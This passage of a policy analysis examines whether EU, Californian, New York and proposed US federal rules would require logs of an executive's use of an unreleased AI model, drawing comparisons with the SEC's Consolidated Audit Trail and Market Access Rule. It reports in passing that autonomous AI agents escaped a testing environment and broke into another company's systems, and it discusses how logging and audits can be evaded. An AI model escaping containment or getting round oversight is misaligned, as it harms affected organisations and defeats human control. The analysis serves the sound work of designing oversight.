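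Conformity depends indirectly on logging, because a system that cannot record events does not meet Article 12. An importer who discovers this must keep the system off the market. But the check covers the ability to log and takes place before the sale. Once the system is in use, the Act does not make each session conditional on a record, whereas Chrome makes each connection conditional on receipts.

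### Whether the executive's system is high-risk

In the executive test case, the unlogged political project can breach the logging duties only if the system is high-risk. For a general assistant, that depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An executive's secret use of the system does not change that purpose.

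The political project would probably not make the system high-risk. Annex III covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but it excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organising a campaign. Private advice to an executive on how to win over a party or weaken a regulator seems closer to these excluded tools, and much of it would have nothing to do with voting.

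The system could still be high-risk because of its other uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing encourage them.

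Whether the Act requires a company to log an executive's political conversations with an internal assistant could depend on whether staff may also use the assistant for hiring. If the company invites staff to use it for any task, including screening job applicants, the whole system may be high-risk, and Article 12 would then apply whatever the executive uses it for. If company policy consistently limits the assistant to programming and research, the logging duties may never apply.

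The provider makes this assessment itself, under the authorities' supervision. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### Whether internal use counts

The logging duties apply only to high-risk systems within the Act's scope. An unreleased model may be within scope even though it has no customers, because the Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service. The definition of that phrase, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces, covers supplying a system to a deployer "or for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A developer that gives an unreleased assistant to its staff in Dublin seems to be putting it into service for its own use.

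This is the most natural of four arguments that the Act covers internal use, all made in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research (Pistillo, 2025). Another is that a company may place a system on the market without selling it, because the Act's definition includes supply free of charge for use in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. Pistillo concedes that this broad reading of "placing on the market" stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase and would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

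The two remaining arguments do not depend on how the company supplied the system. First, the Act applies to deployers located in the EU. A deployer is someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, so a foreign developer's European staff might qualify. Second, the Act applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. A California laboratory that ran a model there and sent the results to colleagues in Paris could be covered.

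A developer could object that the Act doesn't cover an unreleased model. The Act covers AI systems that a provider has put into service, but it covers general-purpose models only once the provider has placed them on the market. Pistillo replies that staff rarely work with a bare model. They use a system that adds an interface, tools and permissions, and Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into its own system and put that system into service.

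The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption concerns the duties attached to models, but the logging duties attach to systems. It therefore probably would not excuse the missing log, even if a private political project counted as a purely internal process.

Another objection is that the Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo interprets this exemption by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which treats small-scale work under controlled conditions as scientific research and the scaling-up of production as product development. A small model trained to study how deception arises would then be exempt, but a system that helps to build the next commercial model would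 not. The analogy is imperfect, as Pistillo acknowledges, because the Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale. It is good enough for the test case if the executive uses a general staff assistant, since that assistant does not have a solely scientific purpose, but a temporarily borrowed research model would be harder to classify.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a system is on the market or in service. Pistillo reads this as the period before any deployment, even within the company. But the boundary is unclear, and a developer could try to describe months of everyday staff use as testing.

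Pistillo concludes that the Act can coherently be read to cover most internal deployment, but that the question remains open. The argument from "own use" is strong, because those words would have little purpose if the Act covered only systems that had reached an outside customer. Still, the EU could have removed the doubt by expressly mentioning internal use, as California did in its 2025 law on frontier developers.

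Coverage is less likely in the test case than for internal use in general, because the executive's project is private and the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. The company might therefore argue that nobody was acting as a deployer during those sessions and that Article 26(6) did not apply. As the provider, it would still have its own duty under Article 19 to keep whatever logs the system generated.

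Location may matter more. If the executive works in California, uses a system that no one in Europe can reach and sends nothing to Europe, the Act does not cover the sessions under any of the four arguments. If colleagues in Dublin use the same system, the company has arguably put it into service in the EU, but it is unclear whether the duty to keep logs would then cover the sessions in California. The Act might not cover a government official's use of the model at all, because it excludes systems used exclusively for national security.

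Suppose the executive works in Dublin and the courts resolve all these doubts against the company. The missing log could then be a breach after December 2027, but the model would still answer the executive's requests. The AI Office might learn of this a year later from an employee's complaint, inspect the Dublin office and fine the company. It could establish that the log was missing, but it could not find out what the executive had asked unless some other record survived.

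## Rules written for frontier developers

The AI Act's logging duties depend on what a system is for, but a newer group of rules depends on who built the model and how much computing power went into it. A developer therefore cannot avoid the newer rules by keeping its assistant out of hiring and policing. Rules of this kind can require three sorts of record: documents about the model or how the company manages its dangers, incident reports filed after something has gone wrong, and access logs. Only an access log would show that an executive used an unreleased model on a particular evening, and none of the EU, California, New York or the main bill before Congress requires one for every session.

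### Europe's duties for model providers

The AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must document how they built and tested each model. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model against theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, and many frontier developers have signed it.

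Signatories keep their model documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, and their records of a serious incident for at least five. The AI Office can ask for these records, most of which the public never sees. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach the model duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In the Code's chapter on safety and security, the provisions on insiders come closest to the executive's case. They call for companies to limit who can access the parameters of an unreleased model, the numbers that make up the model, and to guard against staff who might steal them. An executive who types questions into an approved interface is not stealing the parameters. A developer could log what people ask as part of its monitoring, but the Code does not require a record of each session.

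The Code also has a commitment on responsibility. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories must decide who checks that their risk management works, and that those people must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. A company could do all of this without logging its executive's sessions, unless its own safety plan had promised a log.

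### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It explicitly addresses internal use, which the EU left to interpretation. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks.

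Such a summary contains much less than a log. A company might report that it had reviewed how staff use its newest model and judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. That report could be accurate even if the chief executive had spent every weekend that quarter asking the model how to weaken a regulator.

Incident reports are due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that the law defines a reportable incident narrowly. In July 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This did not trigger mandatory reporting because the definition centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk, and a private political project is even further from that definition.

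Failing to keep a log could still break California law indirectly. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer promises in its framework to log all internal use, an unlogged session would break the law. The developer may drop the promise, but it must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and give its reasons. That notice would alert the people whom Forethought expects to resist the removal of a safeguard, but they would get no warning if a chief executive quietly switched off the log and left the framework unchanged.

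The law requires a company that redacts part of a published document to keep the redacted text for five years, but it has no similar requirement to keep records of who used the company's models.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the act close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

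From then on, according to Davis Polk, developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents, with the heaviest duties on the largest companies. They must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, although Hochul's office announced in December 2025 that repeat violations could cost up to $3 million.

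New York differs from California mainly in its regulator. The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules as well as enforce them. The department already requires banks and insurers to keep audit trails under its cybersecurity regulation, so it would know how to write a logging rule for AI developers. It is less clear whether the act allows the department to add a duty that the legislature left out, and developers would probably challenge such a rule in court.

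The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It might therefore not cover a San Francisco executive's use of an unreleased model developed and run only in California. If the same model also ran in a Manhattan office, the act would cover it, but failing to log the executive's use would still not in itself violate the act.

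### The FRONTIER Act bill

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let outsiders see more than the state laws do. Obernolte introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its duties grow with the size of the company. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The corresponding thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion.

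Most of the records the bill would require are familiar. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks of internal use about every three months. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model before or when they deploy it. The bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company would not need a report.

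The definition of an incident is wider than California's. Loss of control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, so a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in would probably have to be reported within 72 hours. Breaches of these duties carry penalties of up to $1 million, and each further day of a breach counts as a new violation.

#### Auditors with a right to ask

The annual auditor would have access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit. Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. Its work would expressly cover internal use. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften the report first.

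The report would have to describe any material restriction the company placed on what the reviewer could see. A reviewer who asked for records of internal use and learned that none existed could therefore tell the government. This is the most likely way for the bill to reveal a missing log, but it depends on the reviewer thinking to ask. The bill also directs the reviewer's attention elsewhere. It defines catastrophic risk as a danger of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Those kinds do not include a largely bloodless seizure of power, and the definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

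The retention periods protect the auditors' work more than the underlying evidence. A large developer would keep each annual audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. Very large developers and their reviewers would keep the half-yearly assessments and supporting materials for at least five years. If a reviewer had copied one week of log entries as evidence, they would have to keep that week, but the company could delete the other fifty-one weeks of logs on its own schedule.

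#### A condition without a refusing party

One clause resembles a refusal rule, since a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, offices, main owners and contact details. But no technical control or official stops an unregistered developer from running its model. The developer owes $10,000 for each day of non-compliance, or $3.65 million for a full year, which is a small sum for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

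The bill's emergency powers are much stronger. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. An order could apply to particular people, purposes or channels of access, and could depend on whether specified safeguards are present. If investigators found that staff were using a model with dangerous hacking abilities through an interface that kept no records, the Secretary could, under this wording, forbid all internal use except through an interface that logs each session.

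Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. Anyone, including a chief executive, who wilfully broke an order or directed someone else to could go to prison for up to ten years. But the orders are meant for emergencies. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary makes a new finding that the danger remains. The company's engineers would also still have to build the restriction into the software, and an executive could still ask them for a way around it.

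Without such an order, the executive's unlogged project would break the proposed law only if the company had committed in its framework to keeping a log. The same is true in California.

#### The effect on state law

The bill would also bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. Those areas cover most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though it is uncertain whether duties already in force would count as new. A state law that only required developers to log internal use might survive, because logging is not one of the listed areas. A duty to show the log to a state agency would be much more like the disclosures that the bill reserves for the federal government.

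### The White House Accord

While the bill waits in committee, the federal government relies on promises. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The government's AI task force then told the companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

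The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

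None of these commitments mentions access logs. The minimum standards could include them, since a company needs some record of use to know whether its controls work, but each company appears free to decide. The unlogged project breaks a promise only if the executive's company has included logging. Even then, the auditor might discover that the executive evaded it, but the accord provides no penalty.

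International guidance covers the tracing of AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own, more fully than the tracing of the people who direct them. The Singapore Consensus by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists "traceable identity" and "auditability" among ten non-binding principles for managing the risks of agents. In the test case, a record of an agent's actions would help only if it could be traced back to the executive who had set the task.

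### What outside reviewers can see now

Outsiders already review frontier developers by invitation. METR, a research organisation, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and Apollo Research tests them for scheming and deception. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that such reviews covered a company's governance or organisational controls, and the reviews largely left out the risks of using a model internally before release. An executive's missing log would therefore fall outside their usual scope.

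According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation after the Hugging Face break-in consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Investigators working under those conditions may explain a known incident well, but they are unlikely to discover that an executive's sessions were missing from the records, because nobody would have included that question in the agreed list.

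Auditors generally want more access to models, and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. The companies have a point, since outsiders can sometimes extract training data or copy a model's abilities through query access alone. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access an auditor needs, and whether more test queries or computing power could make up for having less. They trained small neural networks as auditors and gave them different levels of access, from the model's answers alone to the calculations in its inner layers.

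The value of access to a model's internals depended on the task. For estimating whether a model treated two groups differently, extra queries and computing power mattered more. Access to the inner layers was decisive in another task, where the developer sometimes cheated by passing off the model's response to a different input as its response to the auditor's query. This supports the auditors' case for access when they have reason to distrust what a company gives them, but the experiment used 1,500 small models built for the purpose, and a frontier model could behave differently.

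The experiments covered queries, computing power and access to the model, and Goyal and colleagues suggest that later work could add documentation and logs. Those matter more to the executive's case than anything inside the model. A model does not ordinarily store a record of who has used it, so an auditor could study its inner layers and learn nothing about a conversation in March. Any evidence would be in the systems around the model, such as sign-in records, network traffic and bills for computing power.

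The dispute is also about publication. OpenAI had the right to remove anything non-public, so the company decided what readers learned. The FRONTIER Act bill takes a more balanced approach to the half-yearly assessments. Companies could redact the public version only as far as reasonably necessary to protect interests such as trade secrets, security and privacy. Officials could challenge a redaction as too broad, and the government could read the full text. This approach would also suit access logs, since few people would want an executive's transcripts published.

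### Auditors inside the company

Gomez and colleagues propose a different kind of reviewer, an internal audit function. Internal auditors, who are standard in banks and listed companies, examine a company's own controls and report to its board. Because they can work inside the company, they may see more than an outsider the company distrusts.

The proposal sorts audits by whether they examine the model's behaviour, the systems around it, or the company's governance. Logging falls under the systems audits, in which auditors would check who can use unreleased models and whether the logs capture the relevant interactions in live operation. They could not establish this by reading written policy. Gomez and colleagues expect systems audits to cost less than testing the models and to stay valid for longer, because logging and access controls change more slowly than models do. To limit leaks, a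 company could make auditors read sensitive material in a secure room, or give them access only for a set time.

Audit frequency matters a great deal in the test case. An annual audit might discover in December that an executive's account had produced no log entries since January. Continuous auditing, which the paper also considers, could compare sign-ins with log entries every day and report a gap within hours. Both checks would come after the model had answered, but continuous auditing would leave the executive much less time to use the model unlogged.

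The auditors also need to report to a board that is independent of management, which can confront a senior executive and perhaps even dismiss one. Gomez and colleagues cite an earlier warning that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies still led by their founders. If the executive is a founder who controls the board, the auditors would be reporting the missing log to people the executive can replace.

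## The SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail

A missing log entry is easier to find when somebody else has recorded the same event. The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database of orders to buy and sell US shares and options. It tracks each order from when a broker receives it until it is filled or cancelled. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of these markets, told the exchanges to build it under Rule 613. Brokers and exchanges both report to the database, so comparing their reports often reveals gaps in one firm's records. However, the reports arrive after the trade, and the trade goes through even if nobody reports it.

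### Why the SEC wanted a single record

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour, in what is now known as the flash crash. Regulators needed almost five months to publish a full account of the crash. *SEC Adopts the Consolidated Audit Trail Rule*, a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, traces the rule to this experience. The SEC proposed the rule less than three weeks after the crash.

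Shares in one company can trade on many exchanges and private venues, and a broker may split a large order among them. Before 2012, no single record tracked such an order across the market. A 1996 settlement of an SEC case led to one audit trail, which at first covered only shares listed on Nasdaq, and another settlement in 2000 led to a separate trail for options. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the release that adopted Rule 613, says that regulators had to "cobble together disparate data" and often could not tell that two orders came from the same customer.

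Regulators could also ask brokers for "blue sheets", once a paper questionnaire and later an electronic form. These list only completed trades, so they omit the main evidence of spoofing, which is the large orders a trader places to move the price and cancels before they are filled. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), investigators now use the audit trail's order data for spoofing cases.

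The commissioners adopted the rule in July 2012 by three votes to two, and the dissenters objected to changes from the original proposal, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Adopts Rule for Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012). The SEC had wanted firms to report in real time, and many exchanges and brokers raised concerns. In one large change, the final rule gave firms until 8 a.m. on the next trading day. It also barred the exchanges, which had to write the detailed plan, from setting an earlier deadline, though firms could choose to report sooner.

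### One order, several reports

Suppose a customer asks broker A to buy 500 shares for no more than $20 each. Broker A isn't connected to the exchange, so it passes the order to broker B, which is. The times below are invented, but Rule 613 requires each event listed to be reported.

| Time | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | Broker A receives the order | Broker A |
| 10:00:00.120 | Broker A sends it to broker B | Broker A |
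| 10:00:00.121 | Broker B accepts it | Broker B |
| 10:00:00.140 | Broker B sends it to the exchange | Broker B |
| 10:00:00.141 | The exchange accepts it | The exchange |
| 10:00:00.142 | The exchange fills it at $19.98 | The exchange |

Each report gives the date and time, the code of the firm reporting and the main terms of the order. A firm that passes an order on must report where it went, including the desk if the order stayed inside the firm. If the customer changes or cancels the order, the firm must report that too. A code for the customer lets regulators connect orders that the same person placed through different brokers.

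Firms must record times to the millisecond or finer and synchronise their clocks, according to the SEC's summary *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017). Brokers must generally keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, or within one second for clocks used only for manually handled orders. The SEC has proposed a new rule with the same tolerances, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). It would require firms to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and to keep records of the checks for at least three years.

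Timestamps from compliant clocks can still show events in the wrong order. If broker A's clock runs 50 milliseconds fast and broker B's runs 50 milliseconds slow, both comply, but they differ by 100 milliseconds. An order that took one millisecond to travel from A to B would appear to have arrived before it was sent.

The system therefore also links reports by identifiers. Broker A attaches an identifier to the order when sending it to broker B, and both include it in their reports. Broker B does the same with the exchange. A subsidiary of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that supervises brokers, operates the database. It joins these pairs of reports into what the SEC calls a "daisy chain" and gives the whole chain one number. The SEC first proposed a single identifier that would stay with the order from start to finish, but it settled for linking the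 reports afterwards.

Reports on a Friday order are due by 8 a.m. on Monday. The operator then checks that each report is in the right format and links to the others. Under the plan the SEC approved in 2016, the operator had until noon on Monday to tell firms about errors. Firms had until 8 a.m. on the third trading day after the order to send corrections, and regulators were to have the corrected data by 8 a.m. on the fifth. Most errors are mundane, as when broker B mistypes an identifier, its report fails to link to broker A's, and B sends a corrected one.

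### What matching can and cannot find

The same check exposes many missing reports. If broker A never reports sending the order, the operator still has broker B's report of accepting an order from A. If broker B reports nothing, the exchange's report identifies B as the sender. Both brokers and the exchange would have to omit the order to hide it entirely, whereas a hash chain alone does not protect against missing reports in this way.

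Matching doesn't cover the customer's first contact with the broker, because customers don't report to the database. If broker A receives an order at 9:40, buys shares for itself first, and then records the order as having arrived at 10:00, every later report will be consistent with the false time, and only the customer could contradict it. There is also no second report when a broker receives an order and drops it. A wrong entry in a field that nobody else reports may also go undetected, because there is nothing to compare it with.

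An executive's conversation with an unreleased AI model is more like that first contact than like a trade on an exchange. The developer owns the model and the log, and often the servers too, so other firms have no duty to report the session and may not know it took place. A regulator that wanted to use matching would have to create a second reporter, such as a separate company that handles sign-ins. An auditor could then compare that company's sign-in records with the developer's log. The comparison would fail if the executive could reach the model without signing in through that company.

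### The unreported order still trades

Suppose broker B's reporting software breaks down just before ten o'clock. B can still send the order for 500 shares, and the exchange fills it as fast as any other because it does not require proof that B has reported anything. B misses its reporting deadline at 8 a.m. the next day. The trade normally settles that same day. The seller gets the money, and the customer gets the shares and keeps them even if B is later fined. By the time the trade settles, the operator may have noticed that no report from B matches the exchange's. B may file late, but if the failure is large or lasts long enough, FINRA may investigate and fine the firm, perhaps years later.

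The fines are small relative to the number of faulty reports. In 2024, FINRA fined Citadel Securities, one of the largest US trading firms, $1 million. According to ThinkAdvisor (2024), the firm made 33 types of error in reporting about 42.2 billion order events, and its reporting failures ran from June 2020 to August 2024. The fine was about one dollar for every 42,000 events. Goldman Sachs paid $1.4 million for inaccurate reports on 36.6 billion events and for poor supervision of its reporting. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), this was the largest of FINRA's 35 trade reporting cases in 2025, which brought in about $5.9 million in total. Banks have paid far more for failing to keep their employees' business messages.

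A smaller broker, Alpaca Securities, paid more per mistake. FINRA fined it $300,000 after it reported about 1.87 million trades late between April 2021 and June 2025, according to FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $300k fine on Alpaca Securities for alleged trade reporting deficiencies*. The fine also covered inaccurate reports and weak supervision, so it comes to at most about 16 cents per late trade. The reports were due at separate FINRA facilities for off-exchange trades, not at the Consolidated Audit Trail, but there too the trades went through without them.

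The low rates have some justification. Citadel Securities' 42.2 billion equal about one in 9,000 of the 379 trillion events the audit trail took in from 2022 to 2024 alone. A wrong field in a report is also a much smaller offence than hiding a trade. FINRA can suspend or expel a broker as well as fine it, and a firm that hopes to stay in business has to take that seriously. Still, the reporting failures at Citadel Securities lasted more than four years, whereas browsers rejected the bad Sabre receipts at once.

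### Where the SEC chose to block orders

The SEC dealt differently with another danger, naked sponsored access, in which some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without first checking the orders. The SEC banned this with the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010. It had proposed the rule that January, almost four months before the flash crash, although Markets Media describes the ban as a direct response to the crash.

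Under this rule, a broker with access to an exchange must have automatic controls that check orders before they reach the exchange. The controls must reject an order that would take the customer over a preset credit limit, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. They must also stop unauthorised people from trading. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks directly and exclusively, so it can't leave them to the customer.

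If the customer in the example has a credit limit of $1 million, the order for 500 shares at $20 passes, since it costs at most $10,000. If someone types 500,000 by mistake, the order could cost $10 million, and the broker's system must refuse it. The exchange never receives the order, so no investigator has to work out later what happened.

Such a rule works only if brokers build effective controls. On 1 August 2012, the day the Federal Register published Rule 613, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. The Market Access Rule required brokers to block such orders, but the SEC concluded that Knight's controls were inadequate and fined the firm $12 million the following year, in the first case under that rule.

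The SEC surely required blocking in one case and only reporting in the other partly because the harms differ. A runaway program can ruin a broker in less than an hour and endanger the firms that trade with it, and a fine cannot repair that. A missing report mainly makes a later investigation harder, and investigators can often fill the gap from the exchange's records.

Blocking orders was also technically easier under the Market Access Rule. A broker already knows its customer's credit limit and the price and size of the order, so it can check them in its own systems. To block unreported orders, the broker or the exchange would have to wait for a receipt from the central database, which would have to keep up with the whole market. The 154 trillion events of 2024 average about 611 billion per trading day. If they all fell within normal trading hours, the database would have to issue some 26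 million receipts a second. If it failed, trading would stop across the country. The SEC could have spread the load among several independent logs, as browser makers do, but even a short delay matters to firms that compete over microseconds.

Brokers also have much more reason of their own to block dangerous orders than to file perfect reports, because they may have to cover a customer's losses.

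The Market Access Rule requires brokers to block any order that has not met the regulatory requirements that apply before order entry. Reporting to the audit trail is not one of those requirements, because the report isn't due until the next morning. If the SEC had required a receipt before order entry, the Market Access Rule would presumably have required brokers to refuse orders without one.

Another SEC rule, Regulation SHO, requires a record before a short sale, in which a trader sells shares that they do not own and usually have to borrow. A broker may not accept a short-sale order unless it has borrowed the shares, or has reasonable grounds to believe that it can borrow them in time, and has documented this. There are exceptions, including one for market makers. The broker writes the record itself, so a dishonest broker could invent one.

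The technical objections are weaker for frontier AI. Even if a receipt took a tenth of a second, the delay would hardly be noticeable, as with hash chains, and executives start far fewer sessions than brokers send orders. A seizure of power would also be at least as hard to undo as Knight's losses, which makes the executive's case more like the danger that the SEC chose to block. But the incentives are less favourable, because a broker that blocks a reckless order protects its own money, whereas a developer that blocks its chief executive may gain nothing.

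### Costs and lawsuits

The audit trail took much longer to build than planned. The exchanges chose a contractor, Thesys Technologies, in January 2017 and replaced it with FINRA two years later. Brokers began reporting in stages in 2020, and the exchanges and FINRA did not tell the SEC that the system was complete until July 2024. That was almost 14 years after the first proposal, according to a letter to the SEC from SIFMA (2026), a trade association for brokers and investment banks.

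In 2016 the SEC estimated that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges and FINRA initially approved a 2025 budget of more than $248 million, over four times as much. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said the costs had "ballooned beyond belief". After the SEC relaxed some requirements, the budget for 2026 fell to about $156 million, nearly three times the original estimate.

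Much of the growth in cost came from higher market volume. The 2016 plan projected about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system received more than ten times that number in 2024. The estimated cost worked out to about $3.80 per million records, while the 2025 budget divided by the 2024 volume comes to about $1.60. Each record therefore cost less than the SEC had expected, but the system had to store far more of them, especially price quotes for options. A log of how a few hundred senior people use AI models would be tiny by comparison, so the total cost of the audit trail is a poor argument against keeping one.

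The industry fought over who would pay for the audit trail as well as how much it cost. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding model that let the exchanges pass their share on to brokers. The American Securities Association, a trade group for regional financial firms, sued, and in 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the model and told the SEC to reconsider. The SEC issued an order on a revised version on 16 March 2026. Eight days later the association and others challenged the funding model in the same court. A separate class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the audit trail at all.

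### Privacy and the value of surveillance

The original plan was to collect customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. Critics feared that a database of nearly everyone who invests in US shares would attract hackers and could let the government pry into people's finances. Chris Iacovella, who heads the American Securities Association, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that a lapse in the SEC's handling of sensitive data strengthened demands to remove anything that could identify small investors.

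The SEC gradually gave way on collecting personal data. In 2020 it let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreign investors and companies, and allowed the deletion of details already in the database.

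Defenders of the audit trail reply that nobody can supervise a fragmented market without one. FINRA (2026) told the SEC that the trail plays an "essential role" in regulatory oversight and the integrity of the market. Names have been removed from it, but regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's orders across brokers, and if the pattern looks suspicious they can ask the broker who the customer is. SIFMA wants a secure central channel for such requests. Having to ask the broker slows investigators down, but without names in the database, a thief who copied it would not get a list of investors.

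A log of AI use could separate names from activity in the same way. This separation would protect a developer's thousands of ordinary employees better than it would protect the leaders. If only six people may use an unrestricted model, anyone who knows the company could probably guess which code in the log stands for the chief executive.

### The plan to replace Rule 613

In April 2026 the SEC asked for comments on the whole system, including its costs, its security and how long it should store data. SIFMA answered that the SEC should pay for the audit trail and run it directly. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the existing arrangement for "insular decision making" and cost overruns. FINRA, Nasdaq and Citadel also supported congressional funding, according to Legis1.

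Atkins took up the idea in August in a letter to the committee that governs the system. He said he had told his staff to draft a rule that would repeal Rule 613 and have firms report to the SEC or an organisation of its choice (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). He expected the change to take until late 2027.

The SEC published its proposal on 20 November 2026. *SEC moves to reshape Consolidated Audit Trail funding and oversight* (Umesh, 2026) reports that brokers and exchanges would continue to submit substantially the same information under a new Rule 17a-26. The SEC would take over the system and pay for it with money from Congress. Comments are open until 25 January 2027. Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that SIFMA supports the plan. The American Securities Association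 also supports it, despite its worries about government surveillance. The system no longer holds names, and the association's members would no longer pay for it through industry fees.

The change would make one agency answerable for the costs. No one was clearly answerable for them when 29 exchanges and associations shared control. The audit trail would also depend on the federal budget, so a Congress that wanted less market surveillance could leave every reporting duty in place and give the SEC too little money to run the database.

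## Fines for unrecorded messages in finance

Regulators depend largely on a firm's own archive to review its staff's messages. They can compare a broker's order reports with an exchange's, but no exchange holds a copy of bankers' texts. For years, staff at many large US financial firms did some of their business through apps on personal phones that their firms' archives did not capture. Between December 2021 and January 2025, the SEC fined those firms more than $2 billion.

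### What a broker must keep

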